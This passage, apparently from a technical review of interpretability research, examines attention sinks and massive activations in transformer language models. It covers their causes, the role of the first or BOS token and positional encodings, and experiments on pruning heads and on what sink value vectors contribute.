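With SGD, this slope nearly stops the growth. Guo and colleagues bound the growth rate of $m$ by a multiple of $\log t/(\sqrt t\,m^3)$. Even at the fastest rate the bound allows, training for a hundred times as long would only about double $m$. Adam compensates for the shrinking slope by adding about the same amount at every step, so $m$ grows linearly. When Guo and colleagues simulated $m$ alone with the same learning rate for both optimisers, it grew linearly under Adam and stayed small under SGD.

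The sinks still appear with SGD because the logit can also rise without a large hidden state, through $\tilde a$, which depends on the query and key matrices. This agrees with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which extra normalisation greatly reduced the massive activations but barely changed the number of sinks.

A model may still rely on massive activations once it has them. When Guo and colleagues set the first layer's output to zero in a toy model trained with Adam, the middle layer's sink logits and values returned to ordinary levels. If the linear growth in OLMo has the same cause, the size of its massive activations depends partly on how long it trained. But the comparison of optimisers comes only from toy models, which were trained at different learning rates (0.0003 for Adam and 0.03 for SGD).

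### Gradients through the sink's value

A different explanation of massive activations starts from the gradient that reaches the sink through its value. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* describes recent work on this "gradient sink" and extends that work to models whose heads have an output gate.

A head's output at position $t$ includes the first token's value with weight $a_{t1}$, so the gradient of the loss $L$ on that value is

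$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_1}=\sum_t a_{t1}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t}$$

Every position that attends to the sink adds a term to the sink's gradient. Suppose 1,000 positions each give the sink a weight of 0.9, and each position's gradient has length 1. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their weighted sum has a length of about 28. If they all point the same way, the length is 900. A word that only one position attends to would receive a gradient of at most 1. The same sum drives the second half of the feedback loop, because the sink's value receives corrections from every position that uses it.

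Large gradients on one token can destabilise training, and a large hidden state reduces them. Peng and colleagues derive this effect to explain why the first token's hidden state is so stable. Normalisation divides a hidden state by its size, which shrinks the gradient passing back through it by the same factor. If the first token's hidden state becomes 100 times larger, the gradient that reaches it becomes 100 times smaller. A change of a given size also turns the vector only a hundredth as far, so the direction that later heads rely on stays nearly the same from one training step to the next. In the gradient-sink account, massive activations arise in response to the gradient pressure on the sink's value.

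The output gate multiplies a head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, which also scales down the gradient on the value. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that without a gate, attention to the first token, the gradient on its value and the dominance of its hidden state grow together during training. With a gate, all three are much weaker. Because they weaken together, this result can't show which one causes the others.

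*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a value-path experiment that suppressed the massive activations but not the sinks. This result separates the explanations better and fits the gradient-sink account. Guo and colleagues' formula does not predict it, because they hold the sink's value at zero and $m$ grows only through the key. Adam could still be necessary for the growth even if most of the gradient driving it comes through the value path. An experiment that varied both the optimiser and the value gradient could test this.

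## Why is the sink usually the first token?

Under a causal mask, every position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its hidden state therefore depends on no other token, so early layers can easily single it out. In Llama models, an early MLP adds a very large vector to that hidden state, and most queries in later layers match the resulting key. But researchers can move the sink by changing the training data, and in some models the sink depends on the BOS token rather than on the first position.

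### What the causal mask does to the first token

Positions 1 to 4 cannot attend to a sink at position 5, so there is training pressure to put the sink near the start. But this pressure hardly favours position 1 over position 2, because in a sequence of thousands of tokens, only the first cannot attend to position 2.

The bigger difference is that the first token attends only to itself, so every head returns that token's own value vector, $o_1 = v_1$, whatever the query and key. Gu and colleagues point out that the first token's hidden state is in effect the output of MLPs applied to its embedding. Two texts that open with the same token therefore have the same hidden state at position 1 in every layer. At any other position, a head returns a mixture of value vectors that depends on the text.

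Mixing also tends to make the output shorter. Peng and colleagues model each value vector as $\alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,s_i$, where $u$ is a direction that all values share and $s_i$ is a random direction at right angles to it. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first position the sum is 1, so the output has length 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a head spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens, the output length falls to about 0.54. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on text without a BOS token, the measured output length was 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th.

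The outputs at the first two tokens differ little in length, so length alone would be a poor signal for an MLP to use. The direction of the output probably matters more. When Peng and colleagues subtracted the output of one first-layer head, the first-position states already formed a separate cluster inside the first MLP. They also cite experiments by Li and colleagues (2026), who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by blocking it from attending to earlier positions. Scaling up a token's hidden state did not turn it into a sink.

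### From one MLP to a key that matches most queries

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) traced the next step in Llama 2 13B. The MLP in layer 3, counting from 0, adds a vector of very large norm to the BOS token's residual stream. The vector stays there until the last few layers replace it with the prediction for the first word.

This vector lies almost entirely in directions that hardly affect the model's prediction. The model predicts the next token by multiplying the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which gives each vocabulary item a score. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions that affect these scores least "dark". A huge vector in these directions can steer attention without making any particular next token much more likely.

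Cancedda removed parts of this one MLP's output to test whether the model needs the dark directions. The loss stayed high until the last 5% of directions was restored. Two further tests, on the residual stream, linked the damage to the sink. The first swapped the dark parts of all tokens with those of another text. The BOS token's state is the same in every text, so only the other tokens changed, and restoring their dark directions made no special difference. The second filtered only the BOS token, and restoring its dark directions sharply reduced the loss.

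After normalisation, the large entries dominate, and little remains of the original word. To measure how uniform the first-position states are in Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues removed BOS from 1,024 texts, so that each began with an ordinary token. After two blocks, these states pointed in nearly the same direction in all the texts.

The key matrix then turns this direction into the short but well-aligned key described earlier. Gu and colleagues split each logit into lengths and an angle:

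$$q_i\cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}$$

Suppose a query has length 30. An ordinary key of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 with the query gives a dot product of 30. A sink key of length 8 with a cosine of 0.8 gives 192. If the vectors have 128 entries, the sink's scaled score is 14.3 higher, which is more than the 11.5 it needs to get 99% of the attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens.

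The choice of MLP makes little difference to this process. Gu and colleagues tried six activation functions in their 60-million-parameter model, and the share of heads with a sink ranged from 13.88% to 18.18%.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the MLP responds to the position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed this using the same model and 300 inputs as in their query-bias experiment, where the first token received 56.3% of the attention from the second half of each text. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced that share to 1.7%. Zeroing the first token's embedding left it at 56.1%, so the share doesn't depend on the word.

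They define an effective position vector, which approximates what the first MLP makes of the raw vector $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = \mathrm{MLP}(p_i) + p_i$$

After the first MLP, swapping the effective vectors of positions 1 and 2 reduced the first token's share of attention to 3.5%, while swapping the raw vectors left it at 55.7%. Later layers therefore rely on the processed signal.

In GPT-2, the sink disappears when the first token's position vector changes, even though that token still attends only to itself. So GPT-2 doesn't rely on the unmixed attention output that seems to mark the first token in Llama models. The sink can also move with the vector. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5 in GPT2-XL, on sequences of one repeated token, 57.63% of heads had a sink at position 5 and 1.44% at position 1.

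Ran-Milo and colleagues note that each part of this circuit, including the query bias and the learned position vectors, is absent from some other model that still forms sinks. They conclude that a fix designed for one architecture may not work in another.

### Positional encodings

If position vectors can mark the first token, models without them might have no sink. Gu and colleagues tested this by training their small model with six positional encodings. ALiBi lowers a key's logit in proportion to the key's distance from the query, and the relative encoding adds a less regular function of that distance to the logit.

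| Positional encoding | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned position vectors | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| Rotary (default) | 18.18% | 3.73 |

The model with no positional encoding developed slightly more sinks than the one with rotary encoding, the type used in Llama. Without positional encoding, a model gets information about order only from the causal mask, so the mask must be enough to distinguish the first token. With ALiBi, a fifth of the heads had a sink at the start, even though ALiBi penalises attention to distant tokens, which should work against one. The model with relative encoding trained badly, so its high percentage of heads with sinks is weak evidence.

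### Moving the sink

Gu and colleagues also replaced the first few tokens of every training sequence with random ones. Randomising only the first token raised the share of heads with a sink there from 18.18% to 27.03%. When they randomised the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, where 14.08% of heads had one, compared with only 1.98% on the first. Randomising only the second token left the sink on the first, in 20.99% of heads. With more random tokens, sinks tended to disappear.

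In the next experiment, every training sequence had the same token at a fixed position, either 1, 2 or 3. The sink formed on that token in 74.11%, 69.03% and 69.64% of heads, respectively, and almost no heads had a sink on the other three of the first four tokens.

Tokens at positions 2 and 3 can attend to earlier tokens, so a token doesn't have to attend only to itself to become a sink. A fixed token gives the MLP an even simpler signal, because its embedding is always the same. This doesn't explain why the second of two random tokens should attract the sink, which remains unclear.

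In one of two further tests that changed the attention mask, Gu and colleagues used prefix language modelling, where the first five tokens can all attend to one another and the loss counts only the predictions of later tokens. A single token still became the sink, but it could be any of the five. The sink token also had the massive activations.

In the other test, Gu and colleagues trained with window attention, so the earliest token that a late position can see is in the middle of the text. They usually found no sink on that token, while the actual first token remained a sink for the positions that could see it. If heads simply favoured the earliest visible token, the sink would have moved with the window. The earliest visible token had itself attended to earlier ones, so its hidden state was not special.

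Small windows prevented sinks. The metric may partly explain this, because in a 64-token test sequence with a window of fewer than 20 tokens, too few positions can attend to the first token for its average attention to exceed 0.3.

### Training with BOS always first

Barbero and colleagues studied how the handling of documents in pretraining affects the sink. Developers usually join all documents into one long stream, with a marker between them, and cut it into sequences of equal length, so a sequence can begin with any token. Under intra-document masking, a token can attend only to earlier tokens of its own document. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. In two setups, they fixed a BOS token at the start of every sequence and let all tokens attend to it.

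| Tokens can see | BOS in training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | None | Marker + text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Whole sequence | None | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Whole sequence | Always first | BOS + text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Whole sequence | Always first | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document | None | Text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Before each document | BOS + text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
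| Own document | Before each document | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Own document and BOS | Always first | BOS + text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Own document and BOS | Always first | Text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Models trained without BOS put their sink on whatever token comes first. Models trained with BOS always at position 1 lose the sink when BOS is missing, and their predictions collapse. They could have learned to recognise either the BOS embedding or the position, but they evidently learned the embedding, so an ordinary word at position 1 does not trigger the sink.

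Loss varies only from 2.67 to 2.70 across the seven working combinations, although the share of heads with a sink ranges from 28% to 91%.

Published models differ in how much the first-token sink depends on BOS. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from the input of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%. Nearly all of the drop came from the first two layers. In later layers, the share was 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without it, so Llama has a second way to form the sink that doesn't require BOS. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, removing BOS reduced the share from 87.45% to 1.87%.

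Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, because BOS falls outside the window as the text grows. But Barbero and colleagues' models lose their sinks in the same way, and they don't use a sliding window. If Mistral's training sequences always began with BOS, that alone could explain Mistral's behaviour.

The effects on loss are very different, however. Mistral's average loss was 2.44 with BOS and 2.39 without it, so it predicted slightly better when it had almost no sinks on the first token. Its heads may have used other tokens as sinks, which this metric doesn't count, or limited their output in some other way.

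### Unmixed values

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, published in September 2026, separates three things that usually coincide at the first position: the BOS token, the rotary position index, and attention that goes only to the token itself. (RoPE is the standard abbreviation for rotary position encoding.)

The researchers first swapped BOS with the 16th token of each text. In Llama 2 7B, 75.97% of heads then had a sink at position 16, but 91.78% still had one at position 1, which now held an ordinary token. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, 63.76% had a sink at position 16 and 16.75% had one at position 1. BOS can therefore cause a sink away from the first position, and in Llama the first token can be a sink even when it isn't BOS.

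The other two tests left BOS out. One gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, and the other forced the 16th token to put all its attention on itself in every layer. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink.

| Model | Position 1, unchanged | Position 1, key rotation changed | Position 16, unchanged | Position 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
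| Llama 2 7B | 93.05 | 92.73 | 0.73 | 83.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.18 | 91.33 | 0.12 | 74.24 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.43 | 15.25 | 3.73 | 15.09 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.73 | 79.31 | 0.00 | 50.85 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.37 | 75.47 | 0.00 | 47.03 |

Changing the rotation hardly affected the sink, except in Mistral, where the sink grew stronger. Forcing a token to attend to itself created a sink in every model, though a weak one in Mistral. The forced token also developed massive activations.

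Rotary encoding affects only queries and keys, so with the attention weights fixed, the 16th token's hidden state is exactly what it would be if that word opened the text. Processing a token in isolation is therefore enough to create a sink. Intervening only in the early layers reproduced most of the effect, which fits an early circuit like the one in Llama.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* argues that the cause is "Value-non-mixing", meaning that every value a token receives is identical to its own. The test inputs were one token repeated 64 times, sometimes with a different token inserted at position 1, 2 or 3. Repeated tokens at the start all developed massive activations, even though they could attend to one another. After the inserted token, the effect faded.

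The first half of this result was inevitable, because identical tokens at the start of a text always have identical hidden states. Only the fading after the inserted token is a finding, and it was inconsistent in Mistral and Pythia. The forced self-attention test is better evidence.

A token can also become a sink without an unmixed value. The relocated BOS token and the fixed tokens at positions 2 and 3 all became sinks although they could attend to other tokens. In GPT-2, changing the first token's position vector removes the sink even though the token's value is still unmixed.

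### Why full stops and newlines join in

The sinks on delimiters in models such as OLMo are harder to explain. Gu and colleagues leave them to future work, and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* leaves open whether unmixed values could account for them.

The simplest explanation is that the model detects the delimiter's embedding, as it detects BOS at position 16. Full stops and newlines occur in most texts and carry little content, so they could be good triggers for an MLP that writes the sink vector. The fixed-token experiments show that training can attach a sink to a particular token. A full stop is a less consistent trigger than a fixed token because its embedding is always the same but its position varies. In a model without BOS, a full stop may still be the most consistent token available.

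Unmixed values could also contribute. A delimiter that attends mostly to itself in the first layers would have almost the same hidden state as if it were the first token. Measuring how much the full stop in OLMo attends to itself in those layers would test this directly.

Cancedda checked whether later sinks resemble the first one. Attention maps of Llama 2 13B often have bright columns at a few later tokens as well as at BOS. Cancedda selected the token-layer pairs in which the token received consistently high attention from later positions, which were 12,236 of 404,748. From about layer 13, the dark part of these tokens' hidden states grew much larger relative to the rest, as expected of a sink, but the states had almost no similarity to the BOS token's state.

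Cancedda concludes that the test does not establish whether these tokens are extra sinks. The cutoff was an average attention of only 0.018, far below the 0.3 that Gu and colleagues require, so the sample may include tokens that heads attend to for their content. If these tokens are sinks, their dissimilar states suggest that the model builds them differently. Measuring the length of their value vectors would help, because sinks that return nothing should have short value vectors.

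### Separating sinks from massive activations

Massive activations can occur without a sink, as in repeated-token sequences. It is harder to show that a sink can occur without massive activations, because the two appear together in ordinary Llama-style training. Gu and colleagues moved normalisation to after each block, which reduced the share of heads with a sink from 18.18% to 13.54%. The hidden states passed between blocks no longer had massive activations, but the vectors just before each normalisation did, so the experiment did not fully separate sinks from massive activations.

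Peng and colleagues separated sinks from massive activations more clearly by reserving a small group of hidden-state entries for the first token. In every layer, a fixed mask keeps only this group at position 1 and sets it to zero at every other position. The key matrix can then give the first token a distinct key without any large hidden-state values. At the three learning rates they had tested before, the share of heads with a sink rose by 17, 7 and 43 percentage points, to between 71% and 76%. Of the methods they compared, this one suppressed extreme hidden-state values the most. Models with a learned key bias also have sinks without massive activations.

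In an ordinary model, the sink and the sudden jump in extreme activations can occur at different layers. *Before Attention Sinks Form*, from October 2026, defines a sink's onset as the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average of more than 0.3 of their attention, counting only queries from the 17th token onwards. In Qwen3, the sink appeared at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40. The jump in extreme activations came at layer 6 for both groups, three layers after the sink formed in the first group.

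The researchers then looked in the hidden states of the whole prompt for an earlier sign that a sink would form. They put these states into a matrix with one row per token, subtracted the average row, and computed the singular values, which measure how much the tokens vary along each main direction. They compared prompts only within the same model and layer, so that depth alone could not predict the sink.

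Adding summaries of the singular values to information about current attention improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer. Average precision, which measures how well the method ranks prompts that form a sink above those that don't, rose from 0.857 to 0.913 out of a maximum of 1. The difference between prompts was clearest two to three layers before the sink. On 372 new Qwen3 prompts, however, the improvement for predictions exactly two layers ahead was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

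A causal test changed the singular values of the hidden states after a layer had computed its attention, keeping the average token, the main directions and the total variation the same. Compared with random changes of equal size, this reduced later sink strength by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, and raised it by 0.056 in GPT-OSS. In Qwen2.5, the next layer's queries also matched the first token's key less well than before. The spread of the hidden states therefore has a modest effect on the sink, and whether it strengthens or weakens the sink depends on the model.

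## Do heads that attend to a sink really contribute nothing?

Deleting a single head that attends mostly to a sink usually has little effect on a model's benchmark scores. But a sink's value vector is small, not zero, and when researchers set it to zero in most layers of a language model, the model's predictions got worse. In many heads the sink seems to add roughly the same vector wherever the head attends to it, and the rest of the model may have adapted to that vector.

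### Which heads can a model do without?

Guo and colleagues tested dormancy by zeroing one head at a time in Llama 2 7B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed many heads at once in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used twelve scores, which are the six in the table and a version of each relative to the head's layer.

| Score | A head counts as inactive if the score is |
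|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights (how widely they spread) | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Low |
| Average length of the head's output over all tokens | Low |

They tested the scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each score they tried several cutoffs, the loosest of which flagged about 30% of heads. They recomputed the scores for every question and zeroed the flagged heads' outputs, so the zeroed heads differed from question to question. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

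| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because it takes the best of eleven scores for each model. But one score, the average length of a head's output relative to its layer, was the best for 8 of the 14 models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report results for that score alone on three models, where it let them zero 8.60% of heads on average, compared with 2.64% when the score was attention to the first token. Measuring outputs after the output projection instead of before it gave 8.29%, so the choice makes little difference on average.

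The two kinds of score also give different locations for the inactive heads. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, heads with high attention to the first token were concentrated in late layers on MMLU and in early layers on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Heads with short output vectors were in much the same layers on both benchmarks.

Attention to the first token is a poor score partly because the sink is often elsewhere. OLMo-2-7B tends to use two sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. The MMLU prompts are also about 3,000 tokens long. The cutoff that flags 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU is an average attention of only 0.077. A head just above that cutoff gives more than 90% of its attention to other tokens, so null retrieval doesn't predict that it would be idle. The low figures for OLMo are therefore weak evidence about heads with strong sinks.

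The test is also stricter than null retrieval requires. Suppose a head attends to the sink at 2,900 of 3,000 tokens and does something useful at the other 100. Its sink score is very high, but zeroing its output everywhere also removes the useful part. This would explain how nearly every head in Llama 3 8B can have a sink on short texts although only a small share can be removed. Zeroing each head only at the tokens where it attends to the sink would be a fairer test.

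In another respect the test is lenient, because a multiple-choice question requires only that the right answer score higher than a few others. A model can become worse at predicting text and still answer correctly. On PIQA, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 21.38% of heads on average. They did not test longer generated text, where wrongly zeroing one head could worsen everything that follows.

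### Pruning heads by their attention to BOS

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes removal as the dominant approach to heads that attend mostly to BOS.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted one head at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. When the deleted head gave BOS a large share of its attention, MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original in all three models. Deleting a head that gave BOS a small share had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy. The drops were clearest in Gemma, which has 272 heads, while the other two models each have more than 1,000.

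This is weak evidence that the sink heads are idle, because deleting one head out of a thousand usually has little effect, whatever the head does. Sok and colleagues then deleted the parts of each model with the highest attention to BOS, up to a fixed share. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Share pruned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
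|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 7.7 | 20.6 |

Pruning the smaller models by 12.5% did little harm. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B by 25% reduced average accuracy by about four points, but it reduced MMLU accuracy from 65.3% to 52.4% and made perplexity 2.7 times as high. A rival method that ranks components by their weights and activations kept perplexity at 10.8 but lost about ten points of average accuracy. Average accuracy and perplexity can therefore rank pruning methods differently.

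Sok and colleagues describe deleting attention blocks together with their MLPs, so some of the damage may come from the missing MLPs. But in Gemma-3-4B, deleting only the 23 of 34 attention blocks with the most attention to BOS did far more harm than deleting four complete layers, which have about as many parameters.

Some individual sink heads also matter. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) deleted heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in video, audio and text. They tested whether sounds lead the model to report things that are not in the video, and whether the video leads it to report sounds that are not in the audio. Deleting head 3 of layer 15, with a sink score of 0.76, improved the two results by 0.88% and 0.48%. Deleting head 10 of layer 24, with a sink score of 0.78, worsened them by 3.43%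 and 0.48%.

They list only six such heads, which is too few to tell how common they are. But a head with a high sink score can still be useful, either for what it does at the few tokens where it attends elsewhere or for what the sink itself adds.

### A no-op needs a short value

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) describe two things a head could be doing when it attends to a sink. The first, which they call an adaptive no-op, is the active-dormant mechanism with a sink value close to zero.

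They prove that a head can do this only if the sink's value is short. Suppose that a group of tokens each give the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their attention, and that the head's output at each of them has length at most $\delta$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector, measured in the same space as the output. Then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

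The proof starts with the other tokens, which share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention and so together contribute a vector no longer than $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's contribution is the output minus theirs, so its length is at most $\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$, gives the bound.

The bound is tight only if the sink takes nearly all the attention. Suppose the longest value has length 1 and the output has length at most 0.01. If the sink gets 99% of the attention, its value can be no longer than about 0.02. At 70% the limit is 0.44, and at 50% it is 1.02, which rules nothing out because no value is longer than 1. A head that gives the sink 50% to 70% of its attention can therefore have almost no output even if the sink's value is not close to zero, because that value can cancel the other tokens' contributions.

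To see whether training produces the empty-sink solution, Fesser and colleagues trained a one-head model on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head had to write nothing at some tokens and remove the token's content at the others. The first position held a fixed token that the model could use as a sink. After training, 99.29% of the attention from tokens that needed no update went to the sink, compared with 1.22% from the others. The sink's value vector had length 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

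Setting only the sink's value to zero, with the attention weights unchanged, left the error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.500. In a separate test, blocking attention to the sink and scaling up the remaining weights raised the error to 0.144. So hiding an empty sink increases the error, as null retrieval predicts.

### Nothing, a constant vector or information

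The second possibility Fesser and colleagues consider is a broadcast, in which the sink's value has an ordinary length and every token that attends to the sink receives a copy of it.

A no-op sink and a broadcast sink look the same in the attention map, but a no-op sink has a very short value vector, while a broadcast sink has one of ordinary length. In the broadcast case, that vector dominates each of the head's outputs, so the outputs are nearly all multiples of it and together form a matrix of approximately rank 1.

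A broadcast sink could send out information about the current input, or it could add the same vector whatever the input. Rank does not distinguish these, since all the tokens of one text or image receive the same vector either way. Interventions on the sink's value can separate them:

| Change to the sink's value | If the sink is empty | If it adds a constant vector | If it carries information about the input |
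|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | No effect | Changes the result | Changes the result |
| Replace with the head's average sink value | No effect | No effect | Changes the result |
| Replace with the sink value from another input | No effect | No effect | Changes the result |
| Replace with an ordinary token's value | Changes the result | Changes the result | Changes the result |

A sink can broadcast information to other tokens. In a second toy task, the model had to pick one token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to all the others. The sink moved to whichever token the model picked, and its value vector was about as long as any other. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value vector in the second layer with one from another sequence, the output changed almost exactly as it would have if the model had picked the other sequence's token.

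They then looked for both patterns in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. The sinks fell into two clusters. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while most in the deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and nearly rank-1 outputs. A version of the model with blank register tokens also had both kinds. Most sinks on registers were no-ops, so a register can also serve as an empty token.

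Interventions on vision transformers matched this division. Replacing a no-op sink's value with zero, the head's average sink value or another image's sink value hardly changed the final representations of the image patches. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with zero changed these representations a lot, but using the average or another image's sink value changed them much less than using an ordinary token's value did. So in the tested heads, even the broadcast sinks mostly added a constant vector and carried little information about the particular image.

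In a causal language model, the mask stops a BOS token from attending to later tokens, so its value in each head is the same for every text and can't carry any information about that text. At most, it can add a constant vector, scaled by the attention each token gives it. Su and colleagues' survey lists this as "Implicit Attention Bias", a separate theory from the no-op theory. A full stop in the middle of a text, or an image patch, can carry information because it has attended to other tokens.

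### Sinks as tags

A constant vector can still be useful if some tokens receive it and others don't. Stephen Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose a "catch, tag, release" mechanism, in which a head adds the sink's value to each token that attends to the sink, and a head in a later layer can use this addition to recognise those tokens.

On this account, the sink's value can be the same every time because the information lies in which tokens attend to the sink. The tag that this value adds to those tokens must have a large enough norm for later layers to detect, so the head is not a true no-op. The tag must also be selective, since it distinguishes very few tokens if the head gives the sink nearly all its attention at almost every one.

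The tagging account and null retrieval could both be right about the same head. A token that finds no match receives the sink's value, and a later layer could learn to use that vector as a sign that nothing matched. The head would then contribute something even when its search fails.

### Sink values that oppose the other tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that sinks suppress information actively. They measure how much each token adds to an attention output in the direction of that output:

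$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot(a_{ij}v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the value after the output projection and $o_i$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer. The contributions to each output sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, and a token whose value points against the output has a negative contribution.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model they tested, the first token received 63.2% of the attention and made 24.3% of the contribution. For Llama-3.1-8B they report 70.8% and 14.2%, but their table has identical rows for the 3B and 8B models, so one may be a copying error. The first token therefore contributes much less than its attention suggests, but more than nothing. Because contribution is measured as a share of a layer's output, these figures don't show whether that output was large.

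In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2. Surprisingly, the value vector of the first token, which is the sink, points slightly the opposite way, with a cosine of about −0.2 to the others.

As a result, a head's output can be shortest when the sink gets only part of the attention. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's weight, $\kappa$ the length of the weighted average of the other tokens' values, and $\gamma$ the dot product of that average with the sink's value. Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of the output as

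$$\lVert o\rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

As an invented example, suppose ordinary values have length 1, the sink's value has length 0.2, the cosines are as above, and the head spreads the rest of its attention evenly over many tokens. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.45 and $\gamma$ is −0.04. The output has length 0.20 when the sink gets half the attention, 0.14 when it gets three quarters, and 0.20 again when it gets all of it.

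To test whether this opposition matters, they shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank. They infer that when a head gives a little attention to each of many irrelevant tokens, a drift builds up because those tokens' values share a direction, and that the sink cancels this drift.

A second result supports the claim that the model needs the sink's value. In an experiment on four models, tokens were ranked by the attention they received, and the values of the top-ranked tokens were set to zero in every layer. The models collapsed immediately when the ranking included sink tokens.

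The sink may help by cancelling the drift, or the model may have adapted to a constant vector. The invented example shows why this is hard to tell. With three quarters of the attention on the sink, the other tokens contribute 0.112 along their shared direction, and the sink reduces this to 0.045. But the sink also adds 0.134 at right angles to that direction. Setting the sink's value to zero therefore brings back the drift and removes a larger constant vector, while making the output shorter overall. Perplexity could rise because the drift returns or because the constant vector is gone.

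One way to separate them would be to set the sink's value to zero and then add back, at every token, the average vector the sink normally contributes in that head. If perplexity recovered, the model would need only a fixed offset. If it didn't, the model would depend on how the contribution varies between tokens, as both the cancellation and tagging accounts require.

### Sinks in multimodal and robot models

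Yoo and colleagues also examined the keys and values of the sinks in Qwen2.5-Omni. These had much smaller norms than those of other tokens, but a few of their entries were large. Setting only the largest entry of each sink key to zero removed most of the attention to the sinks, and accuracy fell from 65.79% to 61.31% on one video benchmark and from 54.14% to 48.62% on another.

They conclude that the keys carry meaningful information. But the drop could occur even if the keys carried none, because changing a sink's key moves attention to other tokens. In the toy task above, a similar change did damage although the sink was empty.

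Their evidence about the values is more relevant. They rotated the outputs of heads at other tokens towards the sink's value, keeping the lengths the same. Accuracy on three tests rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and those tokens then attended less to the sinks. This fits the idea that the sink supplies a shared vector that the model can use, though the gains are small.

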